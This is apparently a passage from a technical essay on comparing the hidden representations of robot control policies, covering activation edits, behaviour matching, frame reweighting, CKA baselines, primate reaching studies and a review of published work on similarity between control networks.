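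The network may also never produce the injected activations in that situation. Activations injected at layer 16 had an average distance of 46.9 from normal activations by a standard measure, compared with 18.0 for normal ones, and only 0.4% fell within the range that covers 95% of normal activations. Part of this gap arose because the sample used to define normal activations didn't include the source tasks. Random directions were at least as far away and didn't make the arm follow the source, so distance alone can't explain the override. But a layer that receives one scene from its injected input and another from the camera may behave in ways that reveal little about normal operation.

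### Smaller edits can show how networks differ

A smaller edit earlier in the network leaves more of the policy free to respond to the scene. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words and tried to restore the missing goal by editing one layer of the vision-language part. When they added a single direction to π0.5's activations at the instruction's positions, the policy completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 without the edit and 6 with a random direction.

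In SmolVLA, a single-direction edit failed in all 150 episodes, but a separate edit for each position worked in 26 of 50. In OpenVLA-OFT, position-by-position edits succeeded in 8 of 30 episodes, hardly more than the 6 of 30 without an edit. The models didn't all run the same tasks, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Still, linear probes identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in all of these models, and that accuracy didn't indicate that the same edit would work in one model and fail in another.

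## What can be learned from policies matched on behaviour?

If two policies move an arm in the same way, their networks receive nearly the same inputs, so the visitation term is small even when each policy runs by itself. A behaviour-matched comparison therefore uses only policies, or parts of rollouts, in which behaviour is the same by a stated measure. But a policy's behaviour comes from its network, so selecting by behaviour also selects among networks.

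### Matching policies, states or training

One option is to train, say, twenty seeds, measure how each policy behaves, and compare only the pairs that behave alike. This holds behaviour fixed, within some tolerance, without altering the trained networks.

To match states, the researcher keeps every policy but drops or reweights frames until the data from the two policies being compared cover the same situations in the same proportions. The policies may still act differently in those situations.

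The researcher can also match policies during training, by teaching networks with different seeds or architectures to imitate the same behaviour. No network then has to be dropped from the comparison, but the trained networks may still behave differently. Cowling trained SmolVLA on the same demonstrations with different seeds, and only one of the resulting policies started moving in every episode. The imitators may also differ internally from networks that learned the same behaviour from rewards.

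### What counts as the same behaviour

Matching policies by score is a poor way to match their behaviour, since two Qbert agents can both reach the top score with only 17% of their visited states in common. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares three policies trained from different seeds to make a simulated robot cheetah run. From the same starting state, one began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

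In *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) prefer to compare policies by the states they visit, because they describe three situations in which comparing actions misleads, though it seems more direct. Two policies may agree almost everywhere except at a doorway, where a single action determines which half of the environment each one visits. They may differ only in states that neither can reach, so the difference never affects their behaviour. Or the environment may be so random that both follow random paths whatever actions they take.

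Each measure can miss something:

| Measure | What a match can hide |
|---|---|
| Score | Different ways of getting the same result |
| Action agreement on common states | A rare choice that sends the policies to different places |
| Visitation distribution | The order of events |
| Trajectories, with time allowed to stretch | How long each phase lasts |
| Contact sequence, or the order in which fingers, block and table touch | The path and timing between contacts |
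| Gait timing, or the point in the stride at which each foot lands | What the rest of the body does |

Dynamic time warping, a common way to compare trajectories, can match one moment in one trajectory to several in the other. The block-lifting policies A and B both reach, hover, close the gripper and lift, in that order, but A hovers three times as long as B, and their visitation distributions are 0.2 apart. If every frame within a phase is the same, their warped distance is still zero. Two policies could therefore be matched by this measure even though their average activations differ because of visitation.

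A policy also behaves differently from different starting states. *Learning from the Test* (2026) used dynamic time warping to group an agent's trajectories from starting states that had exposed faults. It found only three or four patterns in MountainCar, a simple game about driving up a hill, but hundreds in Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, even with the coarsest grouping. Choosing starting states that had exposed faults may exaggerate the variety, but two walking policies should at least be matched from the same starting states rather than by their average behaviour.

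Action agreement also depends on which policy's states are used for the comparison. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) tested this with policies for a simulated dog, trained with three variants of PPO. It measured where each policy's action distribution lay relative to its action limits, using the states visited by each policy in turn and then an equal mixture of them. The variants ranked in the same order in all 18 combinations of state set and seed. The highest and lowest variants were 35.23 percentage points apart on the mixture. Changing the states moved any one policy's result by at most 6.37 points, so a gap of five points between variants would have been much less reliable.

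### Reweighting the frames

Suppose a researcher has frames from policy π but wants them to represent a reference distribution, d_ref. Each frame gets the weight

w(s) = d_ref(s) / d_π(s)

Frames from states that π visits too rarely count for more, and frames from states it visits too often count for less. The table reweights 1,000 of B's frames to match A's distribution:

| Phase | A's share | B's share | Weight | B's frames | Total weight |
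|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Hovering | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Closing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Lifting | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 400 | 200 |

Network B's hovering feature has a strength of 6, so its weighted average is 6 × 300/1,000 = 1.8. This is M(B, d_A), which earlier required feeding A's frames to network B. With reweighting, it can be calculated from B's own rollouts, provided that B's hovering frames are like A's. If A hovers to the left of the block and B to the right, the weights equalise the share of frames in each phase but not the positions.

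Unequal weights make the average less precise. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is 400 × 1 + 100 × 9 + 100 × 1 + 400 × 0.25 = 1,500, so n_eff is 667. If the frames were independent, the weighted average would be about as precise as an ordinary average over 667 frames. Consecutive frames of a rollout are not independent, so the true precision is lower.

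Reweighting breaks down when the policies have little in common. For each state, |p − q| equals p + q minus twice the smaller of the two. Summing over all states and halving gives

TV(p, q) = 1 − Σ_s min(p(s), q(s))

The two Qbert agents are a distance of 0.831 apart, so their state distributions share 0.169 of their probability mass. In the best case for reweighting, the reference policy spends all its time in states where π spends 16.9% of its time. Of 1,000 frames from π, 169 then have a weight of about 5.9 and the rest have a weight of 0, which gives an effective sample size of 169.

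The overlap between the agents could be worse with no change in the effective sample size. Suppose each agent spends 16.9% of its time in common states, equally distributed, and the rest in states the other never enters. The 169 common frames each have a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0, so the effective sample size is again 169. But the common frames represent only 16.9% of the reference distribution, and no weighting can supply the missing 83.1%. Researchers can detect this from the average weight over all 1,000 frames, which should be close to 1 but is 0.169 here. They should report it along with the effective sample size.

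With camera images, nobody can count visits to each state. Kanervisto and colleagues describe a way round this, in which a classifier learns to tell one policy's states from those of other policies. If it sees equal numbers from the reference policy and from π, and D(s) is the probability it gives to the reference, then the ideal classifier satisfies

d_ref(s) / d_π(s) = D(s) / (1 − D(s))

A frame with D = 0.90 gets a weight of 9, and one with D = 0.99 gets a weight of 99. When the classifier is confident, a small error in D can therefore produce a very large weight. Classifiers tend to be confident when frames from the two policies rarely look alike.

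A cruder method is to discard frames until each phase has the same share in both policies' data. From 1,000 frames each, A and B would both keep 400 of reaching, 100 of hovering, 100 of closing and 200 of lifting. Hovering then makes up an eighth of the remaining data, and the networks' average activations differ by 4/8 = 0.5. This avoids large weights, but the result applies only to the mixture of states in the frames that are kept.

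Researchers can train a probe or an SAE directly on reweighted or trimmed data. Neither reweighting nor trimming solves the pairing problem in CKA, because a hovering frame from B still has no matching frame in A's data after it is reweighted. To pair frames for CKA, researchers have to match individual moments, as neuroscientists have done for some time.

### Animals that move during experiments

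An experimenter can't give one monkey the sensations recorded from another, or stop a mouse from fidgeting. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) imaged activity across the cortex while animals performed a well-learned task, and tracked the animals' movements with video and other sensors. They found that movements dominated the cortical activity. A researcher who compared two animals by their cortical activity alone could therefore mistake a difference in fidgeting for a difference in how the animals made decisions.

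*Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* (2025) used a similar approach to check whether apparent signals of past trials in the mouse brain were due to posture. Its linear models predicted each neuron's activity from task variables, such as the animal's choice and its outcome, and from movement variables, such as body position and a compressed version of the video. Together, these variables predicted 32.8% of the variance on held-out trials, and more than 85% for some neurons, but movement alone accounts for an unknown part of the 32.8%. Posture and movement did not fully explain the signals of past trials.

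The same regression is easy to run on a policy, with joint angles, speeds and contacts as the movement variables. If these predict most of a layer's activity, differences in movement could explain much of the difference in activity between two policies' rollouts.

### Monkeys that reach alike

Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, asked whether animals of one species have similar brain activity when they behave alike. Three monkeys moved a handle from the centre of a workspace to one of eight targets. After months of practice, each monkey moved very consistently, with a mean correlation of 0.89 to 0.92 between its hand trajectories. The data came from 21 sessions, which gave 126 pairs of sessions from different monkeys.

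For each session, the researchers used principal component analysis to reduce the activity of the recorded motor cortex neurons to ten signals. They compared animals with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of one animal's signals that correlate best with combinations of the other's. They averaged the four highest correlations.

The rows were paired by behaviour, so row i of both matrices came from a reach to the same target, at the same time relative to the start of the movement. With 15 reaches per target and 15 time bins per reach, each matrix had 1,800 rows and ten columns. Having far more rows than columns avoids the problem that Kornblith and colleagues found with such scores in layers that have as many neurons as there are inputs.

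Safaie and colleagues also measured upper and lower limits for the scores. For the upper limit, they compared two sets of reaches by the same monkey in the same session. For the lower limit, they shuffled the targets and took time windows at random. The scores between monkeys were almost as high as the upper limit and far above the lower one. A decoder trained on one monkey's aligned signals predicted a second monkey's hand movements nearly as well as a decoder trained on the second monkey's own signals. But the ten signals covered only about 60% of the variance in the recorded activity, so the comparison left out the rest.

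In a second, less structured task, the monkeys made four reaches in a row to random places. The researchers paired individual movements by starting point, direction and duration, and threw out poor matches. The scores between monkeys were again close to the upper limit.

In a comparison with older recordings, neural activity was less similar between two related tasks performed by one monkey than between two monkeys performing the same task. This is the result most relevant to control policies, and a large visitation term would produce it.

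Safaie and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour is necessary for similar activity. Part of their evidence is that four mice, whose movements were less regular, had lower scores than the monkeys. But the two groups also differed in species, task and recording method. They also found that scores fell when they shuffled the reaching conditions, which they describe as reducing the similarity of behaviour. But shuffling pairs rows of data from different conditions without changing how the monkeys behaved, so it would lower the score even between two identical brains.

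### Networks trained to reach alike

Similar behaviour might guarantee similar activity, in which case the monkeys' scores would reveal nothing further about their brains. To test this, Safaie and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 300 neurons to reproduce the monkeys' reaches, with ten seeds for each type of network. The standard networks minimised only the error L in the position of the hand. The others minimised

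L + α Σ_i c_i²

where c_1 to c_4 are the four highest canonical correlations with a standard network that had already been trained. A larger α penalises similar activity more heavily. As α rose, the networks' activity became less similar while their reaches stayed almost the same. The same behaviour can therefore come from different internal dynamics.

This was possible because the hand's position has only two coordinates while the network has 300 neurons, so the neurons' activity can differ in many ways without changing the output. The researchers made these networks differ by penalising similarity, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such pairs.

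Other work found differences without any penalty. In *De novo motor learning creates structure in neural activity that shapes adaptation* (2024), networks learned between one and four movements, all with comparable accuracy. When tested on the one movement they all shared, the networks that had learned several movements had more constrained and robust dynamics. What a network learned earlier can therefore affect its activity even when its current behaviour matches another network's.

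Whether two networks look alike also depends on what we measure. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* found that representations differed by architecture, but that the arrangement of the networks' fixed points varied far less. A fixed point is an activity pattern that stays constant unless the input changes. Two networks can be compared this way only if they have the same number of fixed points, as the vast majority did.

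Researchers can also change RL training so that seeds behave more alike. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this by making policies more random where their value estimates are uncertain. Suppose two policies choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is the estimated value of an action and α, called the temperature, controls how random the choice is. If their estimates in a state differ by at most Δ and the temperature is at least Δ/κ, then

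KL(π_1 ‖ π_2) ≤ 2κ

The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities has two parts, one from the estimates and one from the constants that make the probabilities add up to 1. Each is at most κ. If the estimates differ by at most 1 and the temperature is 2, the divergence is at most 1.

Estimates from other runs aren't available during training, so the method uses the disagreement between two critics within the same run. Across 18 simulated tasks with ten seeds each, it reduced the divergence between policies by about two orders of magnitude. Bringing the divergence close to 1 lowered the return by roughly 5% with one base algorithm and by more than 10% with another.

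Randomness alone would lower this divergence, since two policies that act at random have the same action distribution. But the distance between the policies' actions during rollouts also fell, and all the retrained cheetahs began with a wide jump. These tests measured behaviour, so they don't show whether the hidden layers also became more alike. A good way to find out would be to train seeds with and without the method and compare their hidden layers on a shared evaluation set.

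### What carries over to policies

The design of the monkey experiments is easy to apply to policies. A researcher can pair frames by their time relative to an event, such as the first contact with the block, instead of by their number in the episode. Pairing two sets of A's own rollouts in the same way gives an upper limit for similarity, and pairing randomly chosen windows gives a lower limit.

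The conclusion transfers less well. Safaie and colleagues attribute the similarity between animals to brain circuits that evolution has constrained, and the animals also have similar limbs. Two VLAs fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also loosely share an origin, but two networks with different architectures trained from scratch don't.

The monkeys also had similar activity while planning a reach, before sensations from the moving arm could return to the motor cortex and make their activity look alike. With robot policies, the researcher can rule out this effect by giving both networks the same recording. Matching by behaviour is therefore less essential for policies than for animals, and it works best combined with shared recorded states.

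### Selection bias

The states a policy visits depend on its network's weights, so visitation is a mediator. A researcher who keeps only policies with similar behaviour is therefore selecting on an effect of the weights, which can make networks look more alike than they usually are.

Suppose a policy's hovering time is r + h, where r is the strength of the hovering signal in its encoder and h is a tendency to wait that comes from later layers. Across seeds, r and h are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The squared difference in r averages 2 between two random policies, but 1 between policies with equal hovering times. Selecting matched pairs therefore halves the measured difference between encoders. In every matched pair, the policy with the stronger signal also has the weaker tendency to wait, although the two are unrelated across the full set of seeds.

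Selecting pairs by matched behaviour doesn't bias a claim that is only about policies that behave alike. For a claim about seeds in general, the researcher can run every pair on the same recorded states and plot representational similarity against behavioural distance, with no cutoff. Safaie and colleagues made a similar plot for their pairs of sessions. Two policies may also look alike over ten episodes by chance, so the researcher can choose pairs on one batch of rollouts and check the match on another.

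### The policies that drop out

Matching discards the pairs that differ most, which may be the ones that would refute a claim of universality. If Cowling had compared only SmolVLA seeds that reliably started moving, the study would have left out the seed that froze in eight episodes. The monkey experiments also lost data this way, because they included only successful reaches, and in the random-target task at most 29 of 72 possible conditions had enough matched movements.

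Some of this loss is unavoidable, because two policies with no states in common cannot be matched. Researchers can report how many pairs and frames remain at several cutoffs. If similarity is 0.9 among the 5% of pairs that match closely and 0.4 among the rest, a claim based on the 0.9 should be limited to that 5%. Researchers can still test the excluded pairs with recorded states and counterfactual rollouts, though a network may then be extrapolating to states it has never encountered.

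### Similar actions and the last layers

Two policies that output the same actions must have something in common just before the output. If the action is a linear function of the last layer's activations, h, then matched actions on the same states mean

W_A h_A(s) = W_B h_B(s)

where W_A and W_B are the output weights. With 1,000 neurons and seven action values, this ties down at most seven directions in each network and leaves at least 993 free. But those few directions may carry much of the variance. If each last layer had one direction for the action with a variance of 3, and one unrelated direction of its own with a variance of 1, linear CKA would be 9/10 = 0.90. A high score there would mostly restate that the actions match.

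The mouse recordings offer a partial answer. Safaie and colleagues found that scores between mice were as high in the striatum, a deeper region that doesn't project directly to the spinal cord, as in the motor cortex. The constrained networks also show that matched outputs needn't come with similar activity in the ten or so main directions. *Disentangling Multidimensional Spatio-Temporal Data into Their Common and Aberrant Responses* (2015) describes recordings in which macaques' reaches had nearly identical speeds but very different patterns of activity in the motor cortex.

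The researcher can compare layers further from a policy's output, or predict the activations from the actions and compare only what remains. But an arm that reaches for a block moves according to where the block is, so removing everything the actions predict would also remove much of a shared representation of the block's position. A low score after this subtraction therefore doesn't show that the networks lacked such a representation.

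## Which published findings of similar control networks rest on the same inputs?

Researchers have compared control networks by their weights, by their activations on common inputs, and by their activations on each policy's own rollouts. Only the last kind of comparison also reflects differences in which states the policies visit. Researchers rarely state in the abstract which kind they used, so readers have to check the methods section.

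Several of these studies involve robots that walk or run. In *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the first-layer weights of networks that control the same humanoid. In *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023) recorded the memory cells of a policy as it walked a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons that follow the gait of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, Takagi (2022) compared transformers that had learned to control simulated bodies from recorded data.

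The table also includes earlier examples. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), for example, found that representations differed across architectures but fixed points were similar.

| Study and networks | Compared | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues: one humanoid, three motions, many seeds | First-layer weights | None needed | CKA of 0.92–0.94 within a motion and 0.69–0.82 between motions |
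| Halvagal and colleagues: deep Q-network and PPO in a maze | Activations | Every state of the maze | The networks group states by different symmetries |
| The same two algorithms in CartPole | Activations | 500 random states and their mirror images | Only the Q-network treats mirror images as similar |
| The same two algorithms in Pong | Activations | Frames from play, but whose play isn't stated | A weaker version of the same difference |
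| Takagi: three transformers with different starting weights | Activations | 100 samples from a recorded dataset | Low CKA |
| Rush and colleagues: independently trained ANYmal policies | Activations | Own rollouts, aligned by stride | "Nearly identical" structure |
| Wang and colleagues: six architectures, five seeds each | Interpretability scores | Own rollouts | Averages for each architecture |
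| The 2019 universality study: recurrent networks | Activations and fixed points | Inputs set by the task | Different representations, similar fixed points |
| Ostrow and colleagues: 240 recurrent networks | Dynamics | The same 64 input sequences | Almost no difference |
| Huang and colleagues: agents that follow a smell | Dynamics | Own rollouts | Successful agents alike, others less so |
| Ruiz and colleagues: checkpoints of π0 | Activations | Recordings from reference checkpoints | Little drift in the original scenes |
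| The Atari experiment with five PPO agents per game | Outputs | Each agent's recorded frames | Nearly interchangeable in Freeway, very different in Boxing |

Several of these studies found similar networks and some used common inputs, but none found similarity between separately trained policies for a moving body by comparing their activations on common inputs. The humanoid result comes from weights, and the results for ANYmal and the smell-following agents come from each policy's own rollouts. Takagi ran separately trained policies on the same recorded states and found low similarity.

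### First-layer weights in a humanoid

Cheng and colleagues used PPO to train networks for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, to walk, dance or perform a spinning kick. For each motion, they ran 750 training runs with random seeds. The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and 30,000 to 40,000 parameters.

For all three motions, the network receives the angle and velocity of each joint, so 58 inputs are shared. Every first-layer neuron has one weight for each of these inputs. The left knee's angle, for example, is the same input in every network, so the rows of the CKA matrices are paired correctly if the rows are inputs and the columns are neurons.

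This is equivalent to ordinary CKA on 58 artificial observations, each with one reading set to 1 and all the others to 0. For each observation, the first layer's output before the nonlinearity is that reading's weights plus a constant, which centring removes. The networks are therefore compared on the same inputs, with no visitation term. But a walking robot would never produce these observations, and the score doesn't reflect which joint angles occur together in practice.

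The scores between seeds were 0.92 to 0.94. Cheng and colleagues compare this with a score of about 0.5 for two random weight matrices, but the right baseline depends on the shape of the matrices. For independent random weights, the expected score is roughly

h / (h + m + 1)

where h is the number of neurons and m the number of inputs. With 128 neurons and 58 inputs, this gives 0.68. Cheng and colleagues don't state the size of their random matrices, which may explain the difference. The scores between seeds are still well above 0.68, but the lowest score between motions, 0.69, is hardly above it.

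A network may also give some joints much larger weights than others. Suppose two networks do this in the same way but distribute each joint's weights among the neurons at random. The formula still applies if m becomes the effective number of inputs:

m = (Σ_i q_i)² / Σ_i q_i²

Here q_i is the sum of the squared weights for input i. If a few inputs dominate, so that m is 10, the score is 128/139 = 0.92. Two seeds could therefore reach about the published score just by relying on the same joints, even if their neurons combine those joints in unrelated ways. Cheng and colleagues don't report m, so we can't tell how much of the similarity this explains. A stricter baseline would keep the size of each input's weights but randomise how those weights are spread across the neurons.

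Cheng and colleagues' other main finding suggests that the networks do rely on the same joints. Averaged over 50 seeds, the weights were largest for the waist and the two joints that swing the legs forwards and backwards, followed by the other leg joints and then the arms. The pattern was much the same for all three motions. They call it a kinematic prior and suggest that it reflects the humanoid's body.

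### What the humanoid policies had in common during training

The weight comparison needs no evaluation states, but the states a policy visited during training helped determine its weights. The dancing and kicking policies were rewarded for following a fixed reference motion. Once trained, they stayed within an average of 3.7 cm of the reference for dancing and 4.6 cm for kicking, so the seeds ended up visiting very similar states. This may be part of the reason their weights are alike.

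The scores between motions were lower even though the body was the same. Different experience could explain this, but so could different inputs. The walking network receives 99 inputs, including the direction of gravity and the commanded speed. The other two networks receive 154, including the joint angles and velocities of the reference motion. A network that receives a target position for each joint may use the joint's current position differently.

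Training experience can also affect the weights through the scale of the inputs. For this analysis, Cheng and colleagues rescaled the observations to reduce differences in their size. Such rescaling normally uses the mean and spread of the readings in a policy's own training data. If one policy swings the hips twice as far as another, one unit of its rescaled hip angle is twice as large in radians, so its weight on that input must be twice as large to produce the same response to a given angle.

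The researchers also trained 50 new networks per motion to imitate the original ones. The original networks tended to have larger weights, but the relative importance of each joint was nearly the same in both groups. The pattern therefore doesn't require learning from rewards. But each imitator had the same body and initial weights as its teacher and learned from the teacher's rollouts. The study covers only the G1, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment on a robot with different proportions to attribute the pattern to the body.

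The deeper layers are harder to compare this way. The inputs to the second layer are the neurons of the first, whose order is arbitrary, so there is no natural way to pair the rows of two networks' second-layer weights. Agreement in the first layer also doesn't make two networks interchangeable. When Cheng and colleagues averaged the weights of a teacher and its imitator in various proportions, the resulting networks could not complete the motion.

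### Low similarity on the same recorded states

Takagi's experiment comes closer to a shared evaluation set. All three transformers learned to predict actions from the same data, recorded from a partly trained SAC agent. One started from the weights of GPT-2, a language model, another from those of a model trained on images, and the third from random weights.

Takagi compared the three trained models by running them all on the same 100 samples from the dataset. Each sample included up to 20 steps of history, so every model received the same past as well as the same current state. The CKA scores between models were low in the layers tested. Takagi used debiased CKA, which typically deviates from 0 by only about 0.014 for 100 random pairs, so even a fairly small score would be distinguishable from chance.

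We can learn little about competent policies from two of the three pairs, because both include the model pretrained on images, which failed at the task. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, that model scored 2.6 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The GPT-2 model scored 79.5, and the one that started from random weights scored 67.7. These two controlled the same body and learned from the same data, but their representations were very different.

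That pair shows that a shared body and shared training data aren't enough to make activations similar. It doesn't show how two random seeds would compare, because GPT-2 had already been trained on a large amount of text. Takagi ran the performance tests with two seeds, but compared models across the three kinds of starting weights.

The experiment also shows that similar weights may not mean similar activations. Fine-tuning changed most of the pretrained models' weights very little, but CKA between activations before and after fine-tuning was low in most layers. Takagi suggests that skip connections carried changes in the first few layers through the rest of the network. Comparing weights layer by layer could miss this effect.

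### Different learning objectives in CartPole and Atari

The maze experiment by Halvagal and colleagues is the cleanest comparison of learning algorithms in the table, because the researchers could list every state. They also tracked the networks during training, and the differences between the Q-network and PPO appeared before either agent reached its best performance. If each agent had supplied its own states, changes in where it went could have produced the same trend.

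In CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the researchers sampled 500 random states and mirrored each one by reversing its positions and velocities. Both networks had similar activations for states in which they chose the same action. Only the Q-network had more similar activations for mirror-image pairs than for random pairs. But a good policy keeps the pole close to upright, so some of the random states may have been unfamiliar to both networks.

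The evidence from Atari is weaker. For Pong, Halvagal and colleagues took trained agents from a public collection, sampled states during play and flipped the images vertically, but they don't state whether both networks received the same frames. If each network received frames from its own games, the difference between the networks could partly reflect differences in the states they visited.

Testing both networks on the same frames wouldn't make every part of the Pong comparison equal. To test whether a network groups states by action, the researchers used the network's own choices of action, so two frames could count as a matching pair for PPO but not for the Q-network. The mirror-image test doesn't have this problem because its pairs are the same for any network. In that test, mirror-image pairs were only slightly more similar than random pairs in the Q-network, and no more similar in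 PPO.

The remaining Atari experiments test performance after training on another game. After training on Space Invaders, the Q-network's score in Breakout was 5.45, compared with 4.15 without that training. PPO's score hardly changed, from 5.13 to 5.06. Halvagal and colleagues see a link with the symmetries in the networks but acknowledge that they haven't shown it is causal. The scores measure performance, so they aren't a second measurement of the representations.

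### Loops in a walking robot

Rush and colleagues gave ANYmal's policy a recurrent layer with 128 memory cells. After training, they ran 100 copies of the policy at each walking speed, aligned the recordings to the moment the front right foot left the ground, and averaged them. When they plotted the averaged activity along the directions of greatest variance, it formed a smooth loop that repeated with each stride.

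Independently trained agents had different activity in individual cells, but Rush and colleagues describe the overall structure as nearly identical. They report no similarity score in the main text. Similar loops in activity are weak evidence of similar networks, because almost any system that follows a repeated movement will trace a loop. An untrained recurrent layer might also trace one if it received a walking robot's observations. Running such a layer on the recorded observations would show how much of the structure comes from training.

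They also gave a robot a sudden push while it walked forwards. The network's activity left the loop and returned within one or two strides, so they conclude that the loop is stable. This was a closed-loop test, so the stability belongs to the robot and its network together. A network without memory could behave the same way if the legs returned to their usual rhythm. To test whether the memory cells can produce the rhythm by themselves, a researcher could hold the observation constant and see whether the activity keeps repeating.

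The 2019 universality study avoided this difficulty because its networks' outputs didn't affect their inputs, so a fixed point was a property of the network alone. To find a fixed point of a walking policy, a researcher would have to choose one moment in the stride, hold the observation constant at its value then, and use that same observation for every network.

One ANYmal result compares motor commands with memory cells within a single policy, so it doesn't depend on comparing agents. The motor commands traced a sharper path, which often crossed or came close to itself. Both recordings came from the same rollouts, so differences in visited states can't explain the contrast.

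### A gait neuron in one network

In the HalfCheetah experiment, Wang and colleagues trained five seeds of each architecture and found a neuron whose activity followed the phases of the stride, but they show this neuron in only one example network. They averaged interpretability scores over the five seeds, which doesn't involve matching neurons between networks. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether gait neurons recur across seeds.

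For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the robot's state. The tree for neuron 7, the gait neuron, uses the angle of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin to separate time on the ground from time in the air. Neuron 3 responded when a foot landed too early or the robot flipped forwards. The robot's average reward for moving forwards was 5.4 in the step after a frame classified as an early landing, and 6.2 after other frames.

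The data for the trees came from 100 rollouts of each policy, and every final branch of a tree had to contain at least 10% of the frames. If a policy flipped forwards in only 5% of its frames, the tree couldn't have a branch for flipping alone, even if one of the policy's neurons responded to flips perfectly. Two identical neurons could therefore get different trees if one robot flipped less often than the other.

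The architecture with the best average interpretability scores, a sparsely connected recurrent network called a neural circuit policy, also ran most consistently. Its return was 5,823 with a reported spread of 513 across seeds, while the spread for every other architecture was at least 1,449. Its neurons may really be easier to interpret, or its more regular gait may be easier to describe with a small tree. Running all the networks on the same recorded gaits and training the trees on that data would distinguish between these explanations.

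### Do bodies and physics make policies alike?

One might expect control policies to have more similar representations than language models. A humanoid will fall if its policy ignores balance, whatever the policy's architecture, while a text can have many acceptable continuations. Policies for the same robot also control the same joints and motors. The kinematic prior fits this argument.

However, models that control the same body can still differ a lot. The PPO agents that Lan and colleagues tested controlled the same humanoid, but each balanced in its own posture. Takagi's two working Hopper models had the same body and data, but their representations had low similarity. Physics clearly limits which policies succeed, but these results don't show that it limits their representations more than text limits those of language models.

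Comparing networks on inputs from their own rollouts could bias the similarity score in either direction. As in the earlier example of two walking robots, a shared stride can raise the score for quite different networks, and different speeds or postures can lower it for similar ones.

Even common inputs don't make CKA scores from the two fields comparable. Suppose two walking policies each vary along ten independent directions. Two follow the stride, are common to both networks and have a variance of 4, and the other eight are unrelated between networks and have a variance of 1. CKA is then

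(4² + 4²) / (4² + 4² + 8 × 1²) = 32/40 = 0.80

Now suppose two language models also share two of ten directions, but each direction has a variance of 1.6. The total variance is the same as before, but CKA is only 2/10 = 0.20. The walking policies' CKA is four times as high because the stride accounts for so much of their variance.

### What a fair comparison with language models would need

The training runs should differ in the same way in both fields. Policies that imitate a fixed set of demonstrations correspond to language models trained on a fixed set of texts. RL policies choose part of their training data, so language models that also learn from text they generate would be a better match for them. Two VLAs built on the same pretrained model wouldn't be a fair match for two language models trained from scratch.

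The networks should have similar capacity. The humanoid networks have at most about 40,000 parameters, while even a small language model has many millions. *Dogs aren't Cars* found the highest mutual CKA among the vision models with the least capacity, so small control networks may look more alike simply because they are small. Researchers could train small language models or use larger policies, and compare layers at the same relative depth.

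The variety of the inputs also matters. ANYmal takes 1 to 2.5 strides per second, and Rush and colleagues recorded 50 frames per second. A sample of 1,000 frames therefore covers 20 seconds and contains 20 to 50 repetitions of much the same movement. A thousand Wikipedia passages are far more varied. A fairer comparison would match walking with a narrow kind of text, such as weather reports, or use policies that perform many different tasks.

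For each field, the researcher would also need the score between untrained networks on the same inputs and the score after removing the most obvious common structure. This could mean comparing only frames from the same phase of the stride for a robot, or only passages on the same topic for a language model. If the policies' advantage disappeared within phases, it would have come mostly from the rhythm of walking.

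Halvagal and colleagues gave a language model a text version of a maze task that RL agents had learned. They described a smaller version of the maze to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, either as a list of connections or as a diagram made of text characters, and recorded the model's activations for each starting position. In both formats, the activations grouped positions with the same best action. They reflected the maze's symmetry, beyond grouping positions at the same depth, only when the model was given the diagram.

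This result shows that a language model's representation can depend on how researchers present the same task. But it comes from one model, so it doesn't show whether separately trained language models are more or less alike than separately trained policies. That comparison would have to use the same text for every language model and ideally repeat the test with several formats.

Testing the role of the body would require varying it. Researchers could train several seeds for each of two robots on the same task, then compare how similar the networks are within each robot and between robots. They would have to match the robots' states, which is difficult if the robots have different joints. None of the studies in the table compares separately trained policies for different bodies in this way.

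None of these studies compares the hidden layers of the same set of separately trained policies both on their own rollouts and on shared states. Ruiz and colleagues took measurements with and without teacher forcing, but only on checkpoints from one training run. For walking policies, measuring the same set both ways would show whether their shared rhythm raises the similarity more than their different styles lower it.
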